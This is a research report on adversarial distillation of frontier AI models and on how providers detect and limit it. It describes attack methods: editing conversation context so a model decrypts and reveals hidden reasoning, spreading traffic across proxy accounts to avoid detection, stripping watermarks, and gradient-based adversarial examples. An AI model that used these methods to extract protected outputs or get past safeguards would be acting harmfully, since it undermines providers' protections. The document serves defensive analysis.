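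A House committee found the same mixture of customers in its April report, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Customers of services built on public relay software included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, and Peking and Tsinghua universities. The most popular listings for resold accounts on the shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions.

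This market makes attribution harder. A developer can buy Claude's answers without querying Claude, and a fraudulent account may belong to a student who only wants homework help. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Counting every exchange on such a network as distillation would overstate the campaign. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained how it separated distillation from the other requests.

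### The White House memorandum and Kimi K3

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, issued a memorandum about distillation. Anthropic dates the start of the Alibaba campaign to the day before. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is an important part of AI development. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good practice, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that Kratsios had committed only to exploring such measures.

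Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, a week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post as saying "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Fable was then Anthropic's leading public model. Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment from CyberScoop, a security news site.

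Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied publicly. He pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The dates rule out training all of K3 on Fable's answers, but they don't rule out using those answers in a late stage of fine-tuning, which needs far less data and time. Moonshot may also have had more than two weeks. Uren reported on 3 July that Anthropic was restoring access to Fable after the US government lifted temporary export controls, so some customers had used it before 1 July. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that one illicit distillation case involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class. That makes the accusation more plausible, but the White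 House has not published the information behind it.

### OpenAI's July case

In OpenAI's case, a group manipulated its models into revealing their hidden reasoning traces. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a CyberScoop article. OpenAI first noticed a small amount of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

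The 16,000 prompts average four per user, so hardly any of these users would have stood out. The total is also far smaller than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's cases. But each successful prompt may have been more useful for training, because student models in OpenAI's experiment usually learned more from full traces than from summaries.

OpenAI disclosed the case on 30 September. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it didn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution and declined to tell CyberScoop more "for security reasons". That concern is legitimate, since a detailed explanation could teach the next group what to hide. But readers are less able to judge OpenAI's attribution than the one in Anthropic's February account, which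 at least listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had used.

There is also some weak evidence from outside the company. In August, independent researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI. They also questioned several models and saw behaviour in Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that was consistent with training on stolen reasoning. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack, a technology news site, that there was "no proof" and that they had only observed the models' behaviour. A model can also come to behave like another without any theft, for example by training on conversations that people have posted online.

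### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

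For DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models that they say it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models didn't exist yet:

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
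| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product name. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

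At least eight of the 12 models therefore came out too late to have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek kept the same names for its updates. It released a new R1 in May 2025 and several versions of V3 during that year. Even so, the three newest models on the list came out after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

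The claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say it used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. Again, the agencies may have meant an update. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a licence that lets people build on it, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to train on its outputs.

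DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o before it released R1, but neither is a reasoning model. The obvious American source for R1's reasoning would have been OpenAI's o1, which isn't on the list. The advisory is therefore poor evidence for the popular belief that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, although its web data would have included some AI-generated text.

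The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, which states that the amount covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on data. People who treated it as the full cost of building the model were mistaken, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

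### From a suspicious account to a trained model

Evidence that a company's staff queried a model doesn't prove that the company trained on the answers. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for everyday software work and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. An engineer who uses Claude to fix a bug also leaves metadata that leads back to the company, and may be breaking Anthropic's rules, but isn't necessarily distilling anything.

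The content of the prompts can help distinguish distillation from ordinary use. Anthropic describes near-identical prompts, all aimed at one narrow ability, arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. That looks much more like producing training data than like office work. The best evidence would be the training records, which only the accused companies have.

Even proof that a developer trained on another model's outputs would not show how much the training helped. Just Security supports sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a campaign transfers. A campaign's size is only a rough guide to its effect. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many, so even the largest campaigns could supply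 only a small part of a pre-training corpus. Fine-tuning needs much less data. DeepSeek trained its smaller distilled R1 models on about 800,000 examples, so 13 million good answers could make up most of a developer's fine-tuning data.

### How much of China's progress it explains

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the most detailed case that Americans overestimate distillation. It accepts that distillation can be a shortcut and bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks. But it argues that a developer can't get a network's design or efficiency from another model's answers, and that Chinese developers have made many of their advances in these areas. Its examples include DeepSeek's methods for reducing the memory and computation a model needs to process long texts. DeepSeek published these methods,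 so developers elsewhere can study and use them.

This is a good argument against the view that Chinese developers have only copied. It is a weaker reply to the claim that distillation saved them a lot of time, since a company can design an efficient network and then fine-tune it on Claude's answers. Fudan also points to the growing role of reinforcement learning, but distillation can help with that too.

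If distillation matters greatly to Chinese developers, blocking it should slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that this may be happening. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

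The same article suggests that computing power matters at least as much. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the source said it could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, three days before the article appeared, and says a new design lets it match models about three times its size. If that's right, the company can still make progress without whatever it was getting from American models. But this is one anonymous source's account of one delayed model, and large models are often late for other reasons.

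Distillation has probably helped some Chinese developers, particularly with coding and tool use, the main targets of the largest campaigns Anthropic described in February. The public evidence doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of these developers' work.

### Theft, or standard practice?

Kratsios called Moonshot's alleged conduct stealing, and Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called it a "heist". China's commerce ministry rejects this description. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use to learn from one another's models. The ministry also called the September advisory groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on it. Chen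 and Li complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies named companies, models and periods but published nothing that would let a reader confirm the connections.

Both sides agree that distillation is an ordinary technique. Fudan cites Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built in 2023 using outputs from OpenAI's models. The Chinese ministry says that many American companies have also distilled Chinese models. In at least one clear case, CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train an open model from OpenAI.

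However, the comparison leaves out permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. Fudan's other example is the American coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers found the Kimi name in its API, but Moonshot had published the weights for others to use. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading models, and they forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. The campaigns they describe also involved false identities and disguised traffic.

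Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and Elon Musk mocked its February complaint on those grounds. Just Security replies that the campaigns were different because they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that copyright holders can already take American companies to court. It adds that the US government has its own reasons to keep these abilities out of Chinese military systems, however the American companies behaved. That concern may justify a government response, but it doesn't answer the charge of hypocrisy. The point about fraudulent accounts is a better answer, though Just Security concedes that American companies may have broken websites' terms of service when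 they collected training data.

### What the law covers

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and someone who opens accounts under false names to get around a ban will struggle to argue otherwise. In practice, a contract mainly lets the provider close the accounts. To recover damages, the provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts and collect the money abroad.

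Copyright probably doesn't protect model outputs, because US law protects only works with a human author. Several experts in Shen's article made this point and called the accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless".

Trade-secret law is less settled. A provider can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to a customer, but it could argue that the answers together reveal something secret about the model, or that a hidden reasoning trace is itself a secret. US law allows people to discover a trade secret by reverse engineering a product, but not to obtain it by misrepresentation, so a case might depend on whether the court focuses on the questioning or on the fake accounts. Just Security calls the status of systematically extracted outputs a novel question and suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, may fit better because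 the operators used fraudulent credentials. American prosecutors would still find it hard to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

The US government could act without going to court by putting the developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the department had prepared to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the department had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

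Congress has several proposals on distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October, under which NIST would help companies defend themselves.

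The Senate's draft defence bill would also bar the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, as well as any model substantially derived from theirs, including through distillation. If the bill became law, Pentagon officials would have to decide whether an American supplier's model was substantially derived from a Chinese one, and would face the same problems of proof as Anthropic and OpenAI.

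## How can a provider detect and limit model extraction?

Courts and sanctions have done little so far to stop adversarial distillation, so providers mostly have to defend their models themselves. They can look for extraction in single requests, in an account's behaviour, and in patterns across many accounts. They can also limit how much each answer reveals.

### Signs in requests, accounts and campaigns

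A prompt classifier is a program that reads each request and scores how closely it resembles known extraction prompts. Anthropic has built several classifiers for its API traffic to detect, among other things, requests that get Claude to write out reasoning for use as training data. Harmless requests can look the same, such as when a maths teacher asks for worked solutions or a company testing its own chatbot has Claude grade thousands of replies. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that academics commonly distil the big companies' models for research.

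A provider can learn more from all of a customer's queries together. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. Attackers at the time often took a few real images and altered them in small, regular steps. For each new query *x*, PRADA finds the distance to the most similar earlier query *y* that the model put in the same class:

*d*(*x*) = min ‖*x* − *y*‖.

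For an ordinary customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's regular steps produce many nearly equal distances that don't fit this pattern. PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check how well each customer's distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor. In the researchers' tests, it detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false positives. But an attacker can instead send varied natural images, or divide the queries among many accounts so that no single account shows the pattern.

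Language-model providers look for similar narrowness in text, such as the near-identical prompts that Anthropic saw from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A typical prompt, unremarkable on its own, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning.

Billing records can also help detect extraction. Many subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, so a program that collects answers around the clock uses far more for the same price than a person who types questions during the working day. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that run at their maximum immediately or handle as much traffic as a large company.

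To detect a campaign spread across many accounts, the provider looks for features that supposedly unrelated accounts share, such as a payment card, a network address, a prompt template or a daily pattern of activity. Anthropic found it harder to recognise the accounts it attributed to Moonshot as one operation because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes.

### Why most alarms can be false

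Suppose a provider receives a million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. Its classifier catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests.

| | Extraction | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | About 1,000 | About 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 998,900 | About 998,910 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms are correct. The classifier is accurate, but harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks. If the provider closed an account after every alarm, about 11 of every 12 closures would be mistakes.

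A second check can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design for blocking harmful requests, in which a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required. A provider could use the same design against extraction. Suppose each stage catches 95% of the extraction attempts it sees and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Given 100 extraction attempts and about a million harmless requests, the probe passes on 95 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests, and the second classifier reduces these to about 90 and 100. Nearly half of the requests it flags are then extraction attempts. However, this assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless requests,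 the second stage helps much less.

### How linking accounts helps

Suppose the million requests came from 10,000 accounts that sent 100 each, and the attacker made one extraction attempt from each of 100 accounts. Counting alarms per account wouldn't help, because about 90 of the attacker's accounts and more than 900 ordinary ones would have an alarm.

The provider then notices that one payment card funded all 100 of the attacker's accounts. Together they sent 10,000 requests and set off about 100 alarms, 90 for the extraction attempts and 10 by mistake. A group of 100 ordinary accounts would set off about 10 alarms, and rarely more than 20. The same classifier that was right 8% of the time now gives strong evidence, because the provider is counting its alarms across all the accounts that share the card.

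That calculation treats false alarms as random, but they aren't entirely random. A company whose 100 employees all grade chatbot answers would also set off many alarms and might pay with one card. A link between accounts can also mislead, since thousands of students may share a university's network address. A reviewer should therefore read a sample of the prompts and look for a second, independent link before acting. Proxy networks make this review harder by mixing distillation requests with those of other customers.

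### Making each account less useful

Providers can withhold information that few customers need, such as the score of each token. Hiding the scores blocks the cheapest attacks on a model's final layer, but attackers can still collect the text of the model's answers.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in an hour or a day. They work against a single high-volume account but work poorly when requests are spread across a large network of accounts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba were each no busier than a programmer's, so a cap low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary customers. A provider can instead set low limits for new accounts and raise them as customers establish a record.

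Identity checks mainly make fraudulent accounts more expensive to replace, since fraudsters can buy fake documents on the grey market. Anthropic has tightened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10 and collects 5,000 useful answers before the provider closes it. Collecting 100,000 answers then takes 20 accounts, which cost $200. If faster detection closes each account after 50 answers, it takes 2,000 accounts, which cost $20,000. Closing accounts early can therefore matter as much as making them hard to open.

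### Protecting the reasoning trace

Providers have put much of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. But hiding a trace is difficult if the model has to use it later. To continue a long task, Claude needs its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's API gives the customer's program an encrypted copy, which the program sends back with the next request.

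The customer can't read the encrypted copy, but Claude can. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that distillers exploited this by editing the conversation before the reasoning, which could lead Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools haven't changed since Claude produced the reasoning. If they have, it returns an error, or leaves out the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it had seen the most distillation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account.

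On several recent models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, earlier models also can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. Without these limits, an attacker could collect encrypted reasoning from a strong model and look for an older, less guarded model to reveal it.

OpenAI has a similar check. If someone edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). OpenAI also scans outputs, including the arguments a model sends to tools. An attacker could try to make an agent put its reasoning in one of these arguments, such as the customer name in a database search, where a scan of only the final answer would miss it.

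These checks don't stop an attacker from training on answers and summaries, from which Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt useful reasoning.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. In November, OpenAI published tests of how often attackers could get its models to reveal protected reasoning.

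| What was measured | Who measured it, and where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | Anthropic, in real use | Not published | 10 to 100 times lower |
| Attacks that revealed reasoning from an earlier request | OpenAI, in its own tests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacks that revealed reasoning from the current request | OpenAI, in its own tests | 22.9% | 0.9% |

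The main strength of Anthropic's figure is that it describes real campaigns, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller found a new method, the total would miss it and the reduction would look larger than it was. The range is also wide. For a campaign collecting a million reasoning traces, a 90% reduction would leave 100,000 and a 99% reduction would leave 10,000. Even 10,000 may be worth having, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with 1,000.

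杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026) reports that the false positive rate was below 0.1% and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. In the invented traffic above, a 0.1% rate meant 1,000 wrongly flagged requests per million. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the safeguards can still block a legitimate request, and that the customer may have to pay for it without getting an answer. Charging for blocked requests makes it costly for attackers to keep probing the safeguards, but it also makes honest customers pay for the classifier's mistakes.

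OpenAI's tests used attacks whose purpose was already known, so the results did not depend on recognising a distiller. 日本時事新聞 reported that the first pair of figures is an average and compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for the current request come from the AI-written summary in a Chinese news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), which reports that six models acted as attackers.

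The success rate for extracting earlier reasoning fell much further, probably because OpenAI could remove that reasoning when someone tampered with the conversation. It can't remove the current reasoning, which the model needs to work, so it has to rely on training the model not to reveal it and on catching leaks.

An attacker needs about two attempts for each success at the old success rate of 54.0%, and 500 at the new rate of 0.2%. The 16,000 suspicious prompts that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July would yield about 8,600 successes at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The extra failures also give OpenAI many more chances to notice the campaign. However, an average can hide one method that works much better than the rest, and real attackers would use that one. The tests also don't cover attacks that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

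Neither company has shown how much worse its changes make a rival's model. Measuring this would require training one student model on what attackers could get before the changes and another on what they can get now.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider that wants to prove someone trained on its answers can also add a watermark (a hidden signal) to its outputs, or look for a fingerprint (a distinctive trait its model already has).

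In a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the program that generates text uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The division changes at every token, so a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can count the green tokens. If *N* of *T* tokens are green, the test score is

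*z* = (*N* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens has *z* = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 passages of ordinary text would score that high.

A student model trained on watermarked answers learns a slight preference for the same green tokens. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a provider with access to the student's weights could detect this preference with high confidence, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Many of the models that American companies complain about have published weights, so providers can run this test on them.

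Watermarks are most useful against careless copiers, because the signal doesn't reliably survive an attacker who expects it. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning student models on ordinary text removed the watermark they had learned. In 2025, Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks completely with two methods. One reworded the answers before training to break the watermark. The other cancelled the watermark's effect as the student generated text, which took little computation and preserved what the student had learned.

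The provider of a classifier can deliberately answer a few queries wrongly so that it can later identify copies of the model. DAWN, which Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this for fewer than 0.5% of queries, chosen with a secret key. A copy trained on the answers learns the mistakes, and the provider checks whether a suspect model repeats them. DAWN worked against the two extraction attacks the researchers tried. But honest customers also get wrong answers, which would be unacceptable in a medical system.

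Other watermarks use a backdoor that the provider plants in its own model. Someone who steals the weight file also takes the backdoor, so the provider can demonstrate ownership by triggering it. These watermarks help much less against distillation, which usually doesn't copy backdoors.

A provider can fingerprint its model without changing any answers by finding inputs on which the model and its copies make the same unusual mistakes but independently trained models don't. This works best when the copy closely matches the original. A copy made only for the original's coding skill may not reproduce its unusual mistakes outside coding.

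Even a clear watermark match may have an innocent explanation, such as training on chatbot conversations that people posted online. A provider could rule out some of these explanations by using a different watermark key for each group of accounts, because a match would then indicate which group the text came from.

### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to reduce what the attackers gain. Attackers notice at once when a provider closes their account and open another, but if the answers quietly get worse, they may spend weeks collecting data that harms the model they are training.

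The low base rate of extraction makes quietly altering answers dangerous, because 11 of every 12 flagged requests in the invented traffic are harmless. A programmer flagged by mistake could receive code with a subtle fault, and a nurse could be told the wrong dose. The reply would arrive on time with a normal status code, so the provider would have deliberately created a silent failure. Customers can complain or go elsewhere if the provider refuses their request, but they wouldn't know to do either if it quietly altered the answer. On a proxy network, the altered answers would also reach students and hobbyists who share an account with a distiller.

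The intended targets of these countermeasures may be the people best able to notice them. The same advisory says that Chinese developers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect them. These developers can also check mathematics and code automatically and discard whatever fails, which an ordinary customer with one question rarely does.

There is also little evidence that altered answers do much harm to a copy. OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarises a study that compared student models trained on altered and unaltered answers. Light rewording scored 0.990 and complete rewriting 1.012, where a score near 1 means the alteration made almost no difference. Putting errors into some answers made the students worse at conversation but hardly affected their mathematics or coding. I have only this second-hand account of the study. More targeted methods may do better. In 2025, Savani and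 colleagues steered a teacher model's word choices so that its reasoning stayed useful to readers but was harder to learn from, and students trained on it did much worse at mathematics. But Javaheri and colleagues argue that defences against distillation break easily once the student is also trained with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic set itself a stricter standard in February, saying its countermeasures should not make the service worse for legitimate customers. A provider can meet most of that standard by refusing openly, asking for proof of identity, or withholding reasoning while leaving the answer correct. If it alters answers, it should do so only for groups of accounts that a person has reviewed, and never on subjects where an error could injure someone. It should also record every changed answer.

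### What honest customers lose when reasoning is hidden

O'Shei, who writes about AI on a personal blog, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. If a company tells an agent to tidy a database, for example, the agent's reasoning may show, several steps before it deletes anything, that it has misunderstood the request. O'Shei accepts that reasoning traces aren't always reliable but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding them lets a bad process run for longer.

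A summary may keep some of that warning, but it may also leave out the sentence that mattered. Customers can still watch what an agent does and require approval for risky actions, but a tool call shows the mistake only when the agent is about to make it. Hiding the reasoning also deprives investigators of evidence after an incident. The provider can read the full trace, so it could check it for trouble and alert the customer. It could also show full traces to customers whose identity it has verified, although attackers would try to get each exception by fraud.

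Anthropic's protections also create some extra work for developers. Many agents shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, or change their tools partway through, and the API can't distinguish these edits from an attack. Anthropic offers approved ways to do both. Developers can instead drop the reasoning and keep working, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

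### Responding to a campaign

When a provider finds an extraction campaign, it should copy the evidence before it closes any accounts. The evidence includes the prompts and answers, registration and payment records, network addresses, times, and the model version behind each answer. The provider must also exempt these records from its ordinary deletion schedules. They show which of the model's abilities the attackers were after and how much data the attackers collected, and any later legal claim will depend on them.

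It is usually better to close linked accounts together. If the provider bans them one at a time, the operators can work out which behaviour gave them away and move their traffic to the remaining accounts. The joint advisory describes software that moves traffic automatically when a provider blocks one route. But mapping the network takes time, and at the pace of the campaign linked to Alibaba, the operators would collect about 640,000 more answers each day. A sensible compromise is to restrict the most valuable outputs, such as reasoning, while investigators finish the map. Some of the closed accounts will belong to people who only bought cheap access, so the provider also needs an appeals process.

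According to DoNews, OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Operators can replace banned accounts, so a large number of bans doesn't show that a provider is limiting extraction. The price of a replacement account on the grey market, or the number of answers an operator collects from an account before the provider closes it, would be a better measure.

Closing an account can also make some of the stolen material useless. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, says the API can ignore reasoning produced by an account that is no longer in good standing. An attacker who has stored encrypted reasoning may then be unable to unlock it later from another account.

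The provider should next share indicators with other model companies and with cloud platforms that resell access. Useful indicators include prompt templates, network addresses and payment details, hashed where they could identify someone. Campaigns spread their traffic across companies, so a group that looks small to each company may look large when they share what they have seen. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same actors helped it attribute some of its February cases.

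Legal action is most promising against people who sell access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to sell access to its AI service, and a court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The case concerned harmful content rather than distillation, but it shows that a provider can disrupt a reseller's infrastructure before identifying all the operators. A claim against a foreign developer is harder to prove and enforce.

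These measures can't recover readable answers that the attackers have already saved. The provider should estimate what they took and assume that a copied model will have some of the abilities shown in those answers. If the answers concerned cybersecurity, for example, the provider's security staff should prepare for attackers who have a more capable model that lacks the provider's safeguards. The provider can also run fingerprint tests when the suspected developer releases its next model.

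## How can an input make a model fail while it seems to work normally?

In a silent failure, the service is up, replies arrive at their usual speed and in the right format, and average accuracy hasn't changed. The output is harmful only in the cases the attacker chose.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect these failures because it counts every case equally. Suppose a classifier checks a million payments a day and misjudges 1% of them, or 10,000. A fraudster who gets 50 extra payments approved raises that to 10,050, and accuracy falls from 99% to 98.995%. The daily number of mistakes typically varies by about 100 by chance, so nobody would notice the extra 50. The company also won't learn about most of them until cardholders dispute the payments weeks later.

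### Small changes that add up

By 2013, deep neural networks had become very good at recognising objects in photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that such networks classified correctly and used a program to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They found one for every image they tried, and it was usually too slight for a person to see. One network labelled a series of these altered photographs "ostrich".

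These networks performed well despite ordinary noise. The table shows one small network's results on images of handwritten digits, where each pixel's brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Change to the images | Typical change per pixel | Images the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to fool this network | 0.058 | 100% |
| Designed to fool a larger network of the same kind | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Designed to fool a simple linear classifier | 0.14 | 48.1% |
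| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Random noise five times as strong as the designed changes hardly affected the network. A developer who tested it on noisy images would have concluded that it was robust.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts with a linear classifier, which scores an input by adding up its weighted features, as logistic regression does. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most a small amount ε. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight and increases every feature that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, so the largest possible shift is

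ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|).

A malware detector might use 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and label a file malicious if its score is above zero. Suppose a malicious file scores +3. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.05, each change moves the score by at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but changing all 1,000 can lower it by 5, to −2. On the logistic scale, the detector's estimated probability that the file is malicious falls from 95% to 12%.

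The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of features and the direction of each change. With ten features, the same attack would move the score by 0.05. If the attacker changed all 1,000 features by 0.05 in random directions, most of the effects would cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.005 × √1,000 ≈ 0.16. Bringing the score down to zero would take an effect 19 times that size, so tests with random noise miss the problem.

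A deep network has no single list of weights that gives the effect of each input feature, but an attacker can use its gradient instead. Training calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to adjust them. The attacker calculates the gradient with respect to the input, then changes each feature by ε in whichever direction makes the right answer less likely. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

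In the first experiment, altering images of handwritten 3s and 7s raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. An operator who sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would therefore have caught few of these errors. Training a network on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise barely helped.

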